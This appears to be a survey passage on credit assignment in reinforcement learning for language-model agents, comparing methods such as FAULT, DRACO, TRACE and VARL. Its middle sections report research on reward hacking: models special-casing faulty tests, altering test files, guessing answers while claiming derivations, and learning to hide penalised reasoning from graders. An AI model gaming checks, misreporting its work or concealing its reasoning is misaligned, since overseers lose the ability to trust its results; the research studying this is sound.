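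Although FAULT scored 0.494, its largest penalty fell on exactly the step marked as the decisive error in only 82 of the 300 rollouts (27%), compared with 21 of 300 for GiGPO. GiGPO's largest penalty typically came five steps too late. The marks are uncertain, since a second reading of 48 rollouts agreed with the first to within one step only 75% of the time, and nobody reran the agent to check that correcting the marked step would have helped.

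### Where FAULT gained and lost

The main comparison used Qwen3-4B. Learning to diagnose might improve an agent by itself, so Zhu and colleagues also trained GRPO and GiGPO from the checkpoint that had learned to write diagnoses:

| Method | Starting point | ALFWorld success | WebShop score | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Original model | 49.3% | 67.8 | 39.7% |
| GiGPO | Original model | 73.9% | 68.5 | 40.8% |
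| GRPO | Diagnosis checkpoint | 71.6% | 82.2 | 45.7% |
| GiGPO | Diagnosis checkpoint | 80.6% | 83.5 | 46.5% |
| FAULT | Diagnosis checkpoint | 91.0% | 88.5 | 43.8% |

Starting from the same checkpoint, FAULT beat GiGPO by 10.4 points on ALFWorld, or 14 of the 134 test tasks. The checkpoint accounts for 22 points of the 42-point gap between FAULT and GRPO trained from the original model. Each figure comes from one training run, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The WebShop comparison is less controlled because FAULT was trained on a score that gives partial credit and the other methods were not.

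On search questions, FAULT did worse than GRPO by 1.9 points and worse than GiGPO by 2.7. Zhu and colleagues point to task length. FAULT's advantage shrinks as the step limit falls, from 30 in ALFWorld to 15 in WebShop and 4 in search. In a four-step rollout, a penalty for the whole rollout already falls close to the mistake. That explains why FAULT would gain little on short tasks, but not why it would do worse. Perhaps the diagnoses were less accurate on search questions, or the penalties interfered with an outcome reward that was already informative.

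FAULT reduced the commands it penalised, which were valid but had no effect, such as heating an object from across the room. They fell from 3.0% to 1.7% of steps during training. With GRPO, which started from the same checkpoint but had no specific penalty for these commands, they rose from 2.6% to 3.8%.

The variants of FAULT suggest that fading the penalties out is essential. When the penalties stayed at constant strength, ALFWorld success fell to 79.1%, slightly below GiGPO without diagnoses. Refitting the penalty sizes seems to matter less, because a version that kept the unreliable first sizes and had no cap still solved 89.6% of the tasks. An earlier design that spread each rollout's penalty over all its steps reached 77.6%, but it differed in other ways too, and one of its refits failed. None of the variants put the same penalties on random steps.

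### Coverage, Not Targeting

In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison with random steps and reached a less encouraging conclusion. Their agent, Qwen3-14B, handled customer requests in a simulated shop from τ²-bench, a benchmark for service agents. A checker compares the shop's database with the correct final version.

Differences between training runs usually come partly from the data, because each method soon generates its own rollouts. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by collecting one batch of rollouts and training a separate copy of the model on it with each credit scheme. Each copy received a single policy update. They repeated this with up to five random seeds and measured the share of required database changes that the agent made correctly:

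| Training | Correct changes |
|---|---|
| None | 52.2% |
| Pass-or-fail reward, same credit for every turn | 48.4% |
| Partial-progress reward, same credit for every turn | 56.3% |
| Partial-progress reward, credit on the turns that made progress | 51.0% |
| Partial-progress reward, credit on random turns | 51.3% |

Spreading credit evenly across turns worked best. Moving it to the turns that made progress removed the gain and did no better than moving it to random turns. The agent also completed fewer tasks with credit on progress turns (34.0%) than with even credit (40.3%).

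The comparison between progress turns and random turns is much less precise than it appears in the table. It had only four seeds, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −7 to +10 points, which is wider than the loss from concentrating credit. A second benchmark, BFCL V3, gives better evidence because it had eight seeds and the interval for the difference was within about three points either way. Concentrating credit on steps the checker could detect lowered performance by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for random steps.

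### How much of the chain the checker sees

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the checker, which detects progress only when the database changes. To exchange an item, the agent has to look up the customer, retrieve the order and find a replacement before it changes the database. These lookups are necessary but don't register as progress. In 98% of rollouts, all the measured progress came from one turn, although success took a chain of 5 to 8 tool calls. Assigning credit by progress therefore reinforced the final change but not the lookups. Assigning credit to one random turn also left out most of the chain.

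They call the visible share of the chain the verifier information density:

$$V_d = \frac{k}{C}$$

Density is k/C, where k is the number of necessary steps that the checker can score separately and C is the length of the chain. One visible step out of 5 to 8 gives a density of 12–20%. In a small simulated task where each step counted only if all earlier ones were correct, targeted credit outperformed evenly spread credit only when the checker could score about 80% of the chain. BFCL V3 checks the state after every user turn, but this still exposes only about 40% of the chain.

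A further experiment changed how many turns shared a fixed total of credit. It used ToolACE-2-8B, a model from a different family, on BFCL V3 with 20 seeds. The table compares task success with spreading the same total over every turn:

| Turns that received credit | Difference in success |
|---|---|
| One, where the most visible progress occurred | −4.8 points |
| About three, visible to the checker | −1.7 points |
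| About three, chosen at random | −0.3 points |
| All five or six tool calls | +1.0 point |

Spreading credit over more turns helped, and crediting all the tool calls worked about as well as crediting every turn. Ordinary GRPO gives each turn the rollout's full advantage instead of dividing a fixed total among the turns, and this added another 3.3 points. So when concentrated credit performs worse than GRPO, part of the gap can come from giving less credit overall.

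All the comparisons on real models stop after one update. This makes them fair because the data are identical, but it leaves out most of training. A policy that learned more slowly at first might catch up once it generated its own rollouts. It could also fall further behind over long training if lookups never received credit.

### Do the two results conflict?

FAULT concentrates penalties on a few steps and improves the agent, while concentrated credit does harm in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues redistribute a fixed amount of credit, which leaves most turns with none. FAULT instead keeps the final reward on every step and adds penalties to some of them, so the necessary lookups in a successful rollout still receive credit.

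FAULT also has more information than a database checker, which doesn't distinguish useful lookups from pointless ones. A diagnosis can identify a repeated search of the same cabinet as a mistake. Zhou and colleagues expect learned signals like this to help when they reveal more of the chain.

The choice of target has a further problem, similar to the one ACPO and RREDCoT have with failed rollouts. When a rollout's advantage is negative, the whole penalty falls on the turns that made progress. The finding that progress turns do no better than random ones as targets shows that they are a bad choice, but it is little evidence against a method that tries to penalize the turns that went wrong.

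On the other hand, *My FAULT* contains some evidence that coverage, or giving credit to more of the steps, helps. GiGPO was barely better than chance at locating the decisive error, yet it beat GRPO by 9 points on ALFWorld when both started from the same checkpoint. Step-level credit can evidently help an agent even when it doesn't pinpoint the main mistake. It may be enough that GiGPO assigns returns to lookups and searches as well as final actions.

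So the results are compatible, and neither establishes that FAULT works because it penalizes the right steps. Its penalties also rank rollouts by how many errors they contain, which lets the agent learn from groups whose rollouts all have the same outcome. That benefit might remain if the penalties were assigned to random steps in the same rollouts. The most useful next experiment would be to run FAULT with that change.

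### Criteria written for each task

Both papers rely on a program that can check the final result, which many tasks don't have. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) trained agents without any outcome reward. For each task, GPT-5.4 reads the instruction and a group of rollouts, then writes criteria that at least one rollout is likely to fail. It marks each rollout against the criteria and cites the steps responsible. A rollout's reward is the number of passes minus the number of failures, divided by their sum.

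DRACO then redistributes the rollout's advantage across its steps. If p criteria cite a step as a reason for passing and f cite it as a reason for failing, the step's quality is p/(p + f). Higher-quality steps get more of the credit when the rollout's advantage is positive, and lower-quality steps get more of the blame when it is negative, which avoids penalising the most useful steps. Steps that no criterion cites get the average quality, so most of the rollout still receives some credit.

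Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. The table shows the share of ordinary test tasks it completed:

| Criteria | Same credit for every step | Step-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed list for all tasks | 81.1% | 81.9% |
| Written for each task and its rollouts | 82.1% | 85.3% |

The untrained model completed 69.4%, and GRPO with the real pass-or-fail reward reached 80.0%. Most of DRACO's gain over the untrained model therefore comes from the criteria-based reward itself. Step-level credit adds 3.2 points when the criteria are specific to the task. On a harder test set, it added 2.2 points with specific criteria but lowered the score by 1.1 points with the fixed list of general criteria, probably because general criteria seldom point to particular steps.

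Each setting had one training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Gandhi and colleagues also acknowledge that better task performance doesn't prove that credit goes to the right steps. They did not compare their step citations with random ones.

### Credit for making the answer easier to predict

Search agents pose a problem for GiGPO because two agents that type different queries may never see the same page in the same context. In *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), GiGPO did worse than plain GRPO on search tasks of up to 60 tool calls. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 26.5% across four benchmarks with GiGPO and 29.5% with GRPO.

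TRACE doesn't need a second visit to the same state. Like ACPO and RREDCoT, it gives a step credit for making the correct answer more probable. After every tool reply, a frozen copy of the original model computes the average log-probability ℓ of the correct answer's tokens, given everything the agent has seen. The credit for turn k is

$$\delta_k = \log\frac{-\ell_{k-1}+\epsilon}{-\ell_k+\epsilon}$$

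where ε is a small constant, set to 0.1. The logarithm makes progress count for more when little uncertainty remains. Reducing −ℓ from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.41, but reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns only 0.02. As in VinePPO, the values in the middle cancel, so useless extra searches can't increase the total.

A search often only lists links, and the answer becomes predictable only when the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each turn a weighted average of the progress made in that turn and the next two, then adds this to the ordinary outcome advantage. A good search can then get some of the credit for what the agent finds by opening the page, although the middle values no longer cancel exactly.

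With TRACE, the 4-billion-parameter model's average rose to 34.0%. A 30-billion-parameter model scored 38.1% when trained with TRACE, 32.5% with GRPO and 29.7% with GiGPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, spreading credit over too many later turns reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 35.6% to 28.9%, below GRPO's 30.0%. These were single training runs, but the gain over GRPO appeared with both models and on all four benchmarks.

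TRACE credits steps that a database checker misses, such as reading a useful page, which gives the agent information without changing its environment. This works only because the trainer already has the answer and the answer is short. There are many acceptable ways to repair a program or complete a customer request, so on those tasks TRACE would have the same difficulty with alternative solutions as RREDCoT.

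## Good outcomes reached through bad reasoning

TRACE and RREDCoT credit a step for making the right answer more likely, and a lucky guess can do that as well as a sound argument can. Outcome-only training has the same weakness, because a good result reinforces all the thinking that came before it, sound or not.

Averaging over many rollouts discourages guessing if working the problem out succeeds more often. But on a problem that the model can't work out at all, guessing earns more reward, and more rollouts only reinforce it. Rerunning the model from just before the guess doesn't help either, because the guess raises the expected reward. The credit is accurate, but the reward is flawed because it doesn't distinguish a derived answer from a guessed one.

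### Honest answers that taught a model to cheat

Bad reasoning can also become more common when every rewarded answer is honest. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with some test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass the wrong test only by writing a special case for that input, which counted as cheating.

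They made the training data in three steps:

1. Add an instruction telling the model to pass the tests even if it has to special-case its solution. With this instruction, it cheated 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten answers per problem, keep an honest one where possible, and remove any cheating that remains.
3. Train the model on the honest answers, including their written reasoning, with the instruction deleted from the prompt.

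The training was supervised, so the model learned to imitate the kept answers and received no rewards or penalties. It then cheated significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind, nearly as much as a model trained only on cheating answers with the instruction left in. When Azarbal and colleagues trained on the honest answers and left the instruction in, cheating fell.

The reasoning in the honest answers explains much of this. It mentioned the test cases in half of these answers, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one answer, the model planned to satisfy a faulty test by returning the first of three numbers in certain cases, but then wrote code that correctly returned the largest.

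("Perfect" refers only to the absence of cheating. One of ten randomly chosen answers has an ordinary bug. It should count the zeros after each 1 in a list, but it counts the zeros before it.)

### How filtering can backfire

The same answers can increase or decrease cheating, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that with the instruction, the model writes a remark about satisfying the tests in 40% of its answers. It cheats in 55% of the answers with the remark and 10% of those without, which gives the observed overall rate of 28%. The remark then appears in 25% of the honest answers.

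If the instruction stays in the prompt, training on these answers reduces how often the model writes the remark from 40% to 25%. Without the instruction, the model might write the remark only 5% of the time, so training on the same answers raises the rate to 25%. The honest answers also teach the model to cheat less often after the remark. But if it cheats after 30% of remarks instead of 55%, the share of all answers containing the remark followed by cheating still rises from about 3% to 7.5%.

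This would also explain why the effect depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini's answers made GPT-4o cheat more, but they reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often.

The example also suggests that ordinary outcome-only reinforcement learning is safer. The model would generate answers from the same prompt it trains on, and cheating answers would count as failures. With the instruction in place, the remark would get an average credit of 0.45 − 0.72 = −0.27, because answers containing it are honest less often than average. The danger is greater when a trainer keeps only the good answers and changes the prompt. Azarbal and colleagues think this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

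### Other explanations for the result

One alternative explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output doesn't visibly express it. This seems to work best between copies of the same model, so Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

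A reader pointed out that a model trained with the instruction isn't a neutral baseline for that comparison, because it can learn to associate talk of passing tests with the instruction.

Readers raised several other possibilities in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*:

- The filter may have missed some cheating. The dataset had only 146 answers, and Azarbal checked many by hand and removed two or three cheats that the AI judge had missed. The effect had also appeared in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.
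- Filtering may have removed the problems where cheating was easiest, leaving those where talking about it was as far as the model could go. Choosing from ten answers should limit this, because most problems then have an honest answer to keep.
- The model may have had firmer habits about its answers than about its reasoning. Training would then change the reasoning more, and the model would cheat to stay consistent with it.

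The last explanation fits the results well. Training on the code alone would test it directly, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. If the increase in cheating disappeared, the written reasoning would be the cause.

Turner sees the result as support for the idea, central to shard theory, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One reader replied that the experiment shows only that training makes the written reasoning more likely, and that it may do so through different computations from those that first produced it. The results with other models favour this narrower reading, since GPT-4o learned from reasoning it had never carried out.

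Changing the prompt can also reduce cheating. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model solves arithmetic puzzles by writing a program, but it can also alter the file that tests the program. Two Qwen models trained with an extra sentence in the prompt about passing the test cheated almost every time. They almost stopped cheating when the researchers removed the sentence after training. The models had apparently learned to cheat when the prompt included the sentence, whereas GPT-4o-mini had learned to think about cheating without such a cue.

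### Shortcuts on science benchmarks

Models often reach right answers through poor reasoning on hard problems. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if the model replaced an essential part of the derivation with a search, a guess or something it remembered. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions.

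| Problems | Shortcuts, all models | Shortcuts, strongest version in each model family |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Competition | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because only strong models were given the textbook problems. On the two harder sets, between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of a model's right answers came from shortcuts.

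In one physics problem, a model had to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope. It got stuck, recalled from memory that the answer was a parabola ("I've seen this"), and added a two-line justification. In another solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number is 23² × 1867.

Some of the shortcuts are sound reasoning. One problem asked for the six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, tested numbers nearby and found the primes. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory they think the problem was meant to test. But every number has only one prime factorisation, so checking that the six primes multiply to the given number proves the answer. A trainer who wants sound reasoning should not penalise this method.

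The measurements are also uncertain. A panel of AI judges identified the shortcuts, and experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions to check the panel's accuracy. The panel missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the other solutions. Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds. At those error rates, however, the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever they made up fewer than about 30% of solutions.

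False alarms must be much rarer on textbook problems, where the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions in total. A separate correction, based on an earlier judge, also raised the estimates in all three subjects. The estimated rates on hard problems may therefore well be too low, but the estimate for any one model could be too high or too low.

### Does outcome-only training cause the shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues conjecture that outcome-only training encourages models to guess. Such training rewards a right answer however the model found it, so a guess that is right one time in ten earns more reward on average than giving up. They suggest a controlled training experiment to test the conjecture.

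In their comparison of model versions, shortcuts fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% between Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In Claude Opus, they fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers change many things between versions, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the reward.

The test itself also encourages guessing, since the standard prompt asks for a final answer and doesn't offer the option of declining. Ren and colleagues tried prompts that discouraged shortcuts and let the model say it couldn't solve the problem rigorously:

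| Prompt | Right answers | Shortcuts | Right answers without a shortcut | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.5% | 22.3% | 34.7% | 0% |
| Explains that only a valid derivation earns credit | 39.8% | 12.6% | 35.1% | 13.1% |
| Also makes the model name its method first and label any guesses | 33.3% | 6.9% | 31.3% | 22.5% |

The milder prompt removed almost half of the shortcuts without reducing the number of properly derived answers. Many shortcuts therefore seem to occur when a model can't solve a problem but has to answer anyway. Outcome-only training may have taught the model to do this, but these results don't show that.

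### Grading the reasoning as well as the result

The most direct remedy is to reward a right answer only if the reasoning is also acceptable. A grader could then reject both lucky guesses and plans to cheat that the model didn't carry out. If their conjecture is correct, Ren and colleagues favour penalising the process in training.

The grader has to look for the right fault, however. Ren and colleagues ran an ordinary step checker, which looks for incorrect steps, on 226 solutions with right answers. It flagged 85% of the shortcuts but also 53% of the honest solutions, mostly for small slips. A search for the answer can also be free of errors and still avoid the derivation. (They report that 42% of the flagged solutions were shortcuts, but the other figures imply about 60% in this sample.)

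Their specialised panel would do better, but perhaps not well enough for training. If its error rates also held for solutions with right answers, a soundly reasoned solution would keep its reward 83% of the time and a shortcut 39% of the time, so taking a shortcut would still earn more on average than giving up. The model could also learn which shortcuts the panel misses, just as policies learned to exploit step scores.

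Penalising objectionable thoughts in a model's written reasoning can also teach the model to stop writing them while still acting on them. The trainer may then lose the evidence needed to tell whether the penalty worked.

### Matching demonstrations

Another option is to reward answers that look like good examples. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, introduce VARL (Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), which trains a second model, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's own output. The reward for output y is

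$$R(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ passes the check}] \times D(y)$$

where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is a demonstration. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so it can learn to recognise new habits as they appear.

On Countdown-Code, ordinary outcome-only training led to almost constant cheating. Adding a penalty for drifting from the starting model left the cheating rate above 96% at every strength Damani and colleagues tried. With VARL, the cheating rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles the model really solved rose from 20% to 60%.

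An ideal discriminator gives each kind of output the score ρ/(ρ + π), where ρ is that kind's share of the demonstrations and π is its share of the policy's passing outputs. In this experiment, 10% of the demonstrations were cheats. If 90% of the policy's passing outputs are cheats, a cheat scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest solution scores 0.9. The score for cheating therefore falls as cheating becomes more common. Damani and colleagues saw cheating rise briefly around step 30 and then fall rapidly.

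By the same formula, cheats and honest attempts both score 0.5 once the policy cheats as often as the demonstrations do. Cheating should still earn more reward at that point, because a cheat always passes and an honest attempt sometimes fails. In theory, the policy should therefore end up cheating at least 10% of the time. It actually cheated only 1% of the time, perhaps because its cheats looked different from those in the demonstrations. This may not happen elsewhere, and Damani and colleagues don't claim that VARL will always prevent cheating.

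VARL also worked on other tasks. In bug fixing, it raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping edits about as small as human ones. Outcome-only training also improved accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs despite instructions not to. For stories, the discriminator was given summaries because it relied too much on length when given the full text.

The demonstrations for bug fixing came from people, but those for Countdown-Code came from another AI model, o4-mini. In both experiments the discriminator received only the final code, not the reasoning. VARL therefore puts no direct pressure on the model to hide its reasoning, which is an advantage over methods that grade it. But VARL also can't correct bad reasoning. If a model's reasoning includes a plan to cheat but its final code is an honest solution, as happened with GPT-4o-mini, the plan gets the same credit as the solution.

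VARL is most useful when a trainer has good examples but can't write down what makes them good. It needs a reasonable number of examples, and training a policy against a discriminator can be unstable.

### Letting a reviewer divide the reward

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal posted online, keeps the outcome reward but changes how the trainer distributes it. One or more separate models read the reasoning and identify the steps that helped solve the problem. The trainer then rewards only the tokens in those steps. Alternatively, the trainer could rewrite the reasoning without the useless steps and train on the new version.

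A reviewer could withhold credit from an idle remark about cheating, which would address the problem in GPT-4o-mini's training data. A reviewer would help less with shortcuts. If a guess produced the right answer, the guess is the step that solved the problem, and a reviewer who follows the instructions would give it most of the reward.

According to the proposal, the model can't gain by fooling the reviewer, because the final result fixes the total reward. The reviewer only divides that total among the steps, so any extra reward for one step is taken from the others.

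The simplest version of the method rewards every token in a useful step, so a rollout with more of these tokens gets more total reward. A trainer could correct this by dividing a fixed total among them, but the model could still learn to impress the reviewer.

Suppose that at some point a model can write either a plain sentence or an impressive one that announces a key insight, and that it succeeds half the time either way. After a success, which earns a reward of 1, the reviewer credits 10% of the reward to the plain sentence or 40% to the impressive one. Their average credits are 0.05 and 0.20, so training makes the impressive sentence more common even though it doesn't increase the total reward. The extra credit is taken from other steps in the rollout, but this doesn't cancel the effect, because training compares the sentence with what the model could have written at the same point, not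 with those other steps.

A fixed total prevents the worst exploitation of step scores, in which a model scored higher by padding a wrong solution than by solving the problem. It limits how much a model can gain from fooling the reviewer but doesn't remove the incentive to do so.

The author also hopes that the method will make written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it includes the information the model's decisions depended on. Reviewers can assign credit accurately only if they can see how the model reached its answer, so a model that reasons openly should learn faster. But if the total reward for a success is fixed, the model receives the same reward whether its reasoning was open or misleading. Training would then favor openness only if it led to more successes later, which is possible but a much weaker pressure than a direct reward.

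The proposal is theoretical, and the first planned test is on mathematical word problems. The most similar methods have had mixed results. DRACO improved an agent, but the agents that Zhou and colleagues trained did worse when a fixed total went to only a few turns. Neither experiment measured whether the agents' written reasoning became more faithful.

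## Testing whether step-level credit has helped

A step-level method can outscore outcome-only training for reasons that have nothing to do with where it puts the credit. It may have used more compute or started from a better checkpoint, or its lead may come from one lucky training run. Anyone judging such a claim can work through six checks:

1. Give both methods the same total compute, including extra continuations and judge calls.
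2. Start both from the same checkpoint, and tune both equally well.
3. Give the same total credit to randomly chosen steps.
4. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
5. Report pass@1 and pass@k together.
6. Test on tasks unlike those in training.

If the lead disappears at the first check, there is little reason to pay for the rest.

### Equal compute

Here is an invented example. GRPO and a step-level method train the same model with 1,000-token rollouts. For each rollout, the step-level method also samples two continuations from each of four points, averaging 500 tokens each. That adds 4,000 tokens, so its updates use five times as many tokens as GRPO's. They take only twice as long, because the model doesn't train on the continuations. After 100 updates, the step-level method is ahead by four points, but GRPO could have made more updates with the same resources:

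| What both methods get | GRPO updates | GRPO | Step-level method, 100 updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | 100 | 60% | 64% | +4 points |
| Equal training time | 200 | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Equal tokens | 500 | 66% | 64% | −2 points |

Training time is the better measure for someone who rents GPUs by the hour, but the cost of a judge that runs on another company's computers has to be added separately.

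In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal in real training. They cut each solution at five fixed points, sampled four continuations from each, and gave credit for the change in value, much as VinePPO does. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, this step-level method scored 1.5 points higher than GRPO after the same number of updates. But the continuations used 91% of its tokens, so GRPO could make 584 updates for every 50 the step-level method made. With the same number of tokens, the step-level method scored 14.3 points lower than GRPO, and with the same training time it scored 7.8 points lower.

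Versions that needed less computation trailed GRPO by less at equal training time. With one continuation per cut, the gap was 2.2 points. A learned critic, which needs no continuations, finished 0.7 points ahead of GRPO at equal tokens but 0.7 points behind at equal training time, because fitting the critic added almost a quarter to the training time.

These experiments used short training runs, models of at most 4 billion parameters and solutions of at most 768 tokens, so they are better evidence of how fast each method learns early on than of where it would level off. Zhang expects precise credit to be worthwhile mainly on long tasks, and the results in *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trained research agents for 200 steps, fit that expectation. The step-level method was slower than GRPO at first, but it finished 11.2 hours (14.9%) sooner, even counting the time spent scoring credit, and its validation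 score was 3.2 points higher.

The overhead also depends on how a method measures credit. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) presents two versions of its method. One estimates each token's importance from gradients and takes 1.4 times as long per token as GRPO. The other tests what happens when tokens change and takes 4.2 times as long.

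Some researchers try to avoid full training runs by checking whether a method's update points in the direction that should raise accuracy. Singh and colleagues found that this check can mislead. In one experiment, the step-level part of the update stayed closely aligned with that direction while accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. The step-level credit had too much weight, and the model probably over-optimised it.

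### The same start and a well-tuned baseline

Zhu and colleagues trained GRPO from the same starting checkpoint as FAULT and found that the checkpoint alone accounted for more than half of FAULT's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld.

Forking a training run also gives both methods the same starting point. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) trained two branches with the same overall reward and added step scores to only one. With step scores, 53.0% of repairs compiled and were semantically correct, compared with 48.0% without them.

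The baseline's settings matter too. Singh and colleagues tested a method that picks training problems of medium difficulty, and it raised a small model's accuracy by 1.7 points. Doubling GRPO's learning rate raised it by 1.9 points. If they had compared the new method only with GRPO at its default learning rate, they would have missed that changing this one setting worked just as well.

### Credit on random steps

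If the score falls when step-level credit is removed, the credit had an effect, but its location may not have mattered, since extra credit anywhere might have helped. Zhou and colleagues, who found no benefit from location in their experiments, recommend moving the same credit to random turns as a standard control. The updates being compared should also be equally large. In their main experiments, a cap on the gradient's size was active throughout training, so every scheme changed the model by a similar amount.

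In *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the step weights were placed clearly mattered. Shuffling them within each rollout reduced success on ALFWorld from 96.9% to 88.5%. Two other controls did better than the shuffled version, trailing the full method by only about four points. Badly placed weights can do harm, so comparing with random placement may exaggerate the benefit of good placement.

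A comparison with outcome-only training as well avoids this problem. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) gave search agents credit for the evidence that each search retrieved. Their scores measure how closely the answers match the correct ones:

| Credit signal | Outcome only | Shuffled credit | Credit on the right search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the evidence | 51.3 | 52.2 | 54.3 |
| A second signal, AM | 51.3 | 50.4 | 53.5 |

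About a third of the gain from coverage remained when credit was shuffled, and the rest depended on crediting the right search. With the second signal, shuffled credit gave worse results than no credit.

This shuffle moved credit between searches at the same position in different rollouts on the same question, so it kept any general tendency to credit early or late searches. Shuffling within a rollout also removes that tendency. The two controls therefore test slightly different claims.

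### Seeds, repeated attempts and new tasks

Small gains take many training runs to confirm. Singh and colleagues compared two methods using the same training problems and test samples for both under each seed, which removes some of the noise. They still needed 60 seeds to measure a gain of 0.8 points to within about 0.35 points. With three seeds and the same level of noise, the uncertainty would have been about 3.4 points either way.

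Running more seeds doesn't make up for a small test set. When Singh and colleagues accounted for how results vary with the choice of test problems, the same gain was uncertain on the usual 200 problems, but they confirmed it on 1,543 others.

Pass@1 and pass@k can move in different directions. Suppose one model solves each of two problems half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts, the first model solves 99.6% of the problems on average and the second still solves 50%. A method that raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k has made the model more consistent, but the model no longer solves some problems it used to solve occasionally. That may be worthwhile for a product that gets one attempt.

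Pass@k becomes less informative at very large k, because guesses start to succeed. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would solve about 23% of them with 256 attempts at each.

Testing on new tasks shows whether the model learned something general or only habits that suit the training problems. However, changes in answer format can distort the scores. One of Singh and colleagues' checkers accepted answers outside the required box, and their models gradually stopped using the box. A stricter checker could have marked correct answers wrong, making the models' reasoning look worse. Scoring the new tasks with both a strict and a lenient checker would help separate formatting errors from reasoning errors.

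### What 42 papers reported

Zhang's survey includes an audit of 42 papers that introduce credit assignment methods:

| What Zhang looked for | Result |
|---|---|
| A comparison with whole-rollout credit | 40 yes, 2 no |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly, 2 not applicable |
| A test with the credit method removed or changed | 39 yes, 3 no |
| The extra cost of assigning credit | 21 gave a figure, 2 an indirect figure, 12 a description, 6 nothing, 1 not applicable |
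| Uncertainty in the results | 10 repeated the training, 7 repeated only the evaluation, 2 used other statistics, 2 were unclear, 21 gave nothing |

Nearly all the papers had a baseline, but fewer than half fully matched the budget and fewer than a quarter repeated the training. Only 1 of the 15 papers on reasoning repeated the training, compared with 9 of the 27 on agents.

The 42 papers aren't a random sample, and a missing figure doesn't mean a method fails. The audit also has no separate count of papers that assigned credit to random steps. Many of the 39 tests in the third row may therefore show that the extra credit helped without showing that the choice of steps did.

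### The claim card

Zhang proposes that researchers complete a card for every claim about credit, called the CA-ID Card. It has six fields, filled in here for VinePPO:

| Field | Entry for VinePPO |
|---|---|
| What gets credit, and compared with what | One reasoning step, compared with the model's average next step |
| What was the same beforehand | The text so far |
| How the researchers tested the alternatives | They fed the text back to the model and sampled continuations |
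| What happened afterwards | The current model continued, with the usual length limit and answer checker |
| How precise the measurement is | Nine continuations, with a standard error of up to 0.17 |
| How the credit enters training | As the advantage of every token in the step |

The card also pairs the fields with tests that could refute the claim. For example, a researcher who replaces reruns with a method that takes less compute should compare it with exact reruns on some of the data. Nobody has yet tested whether the card improves research.

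Zhang divides the evidence behind a claim into four grades:

1. **Restored-state experiments.** The researcher restores the state before a step, tries different actions and runs each under the same conditions.
2. **Comparisons in recorded data.** The researcher compares rollouts that took different actions from the same state. This reveals causes only if the records contain both actions and nothing unrecorded influenced both the action and the result.
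3. **A model's counterfactuals.** A model estimates what would have happened without the step, and nobody runs the alternative.
4. **Predictions.** A critic, step scorer or judge scores the step, and nobody checks the score against reruns.

The grades apply to claims about cause, not to claims about usefulness for training. Jev's scores are predictions, yet training with them greatly improved agents on ALFWorld. This result is evidence that the scores help training, but not that a high-scoring step caused the success.

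### Noise from feeding text back

VinePPO doesn't quite meet the first grade, because feeding text back to a model doesn't exactly restore its internal state. Computers round when they do arithmetic, and the rounding depends on what else the hardware is processing and on whether the model is processing the text as input or generating it. The differences are tiny, but they can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the continuations then diverge.

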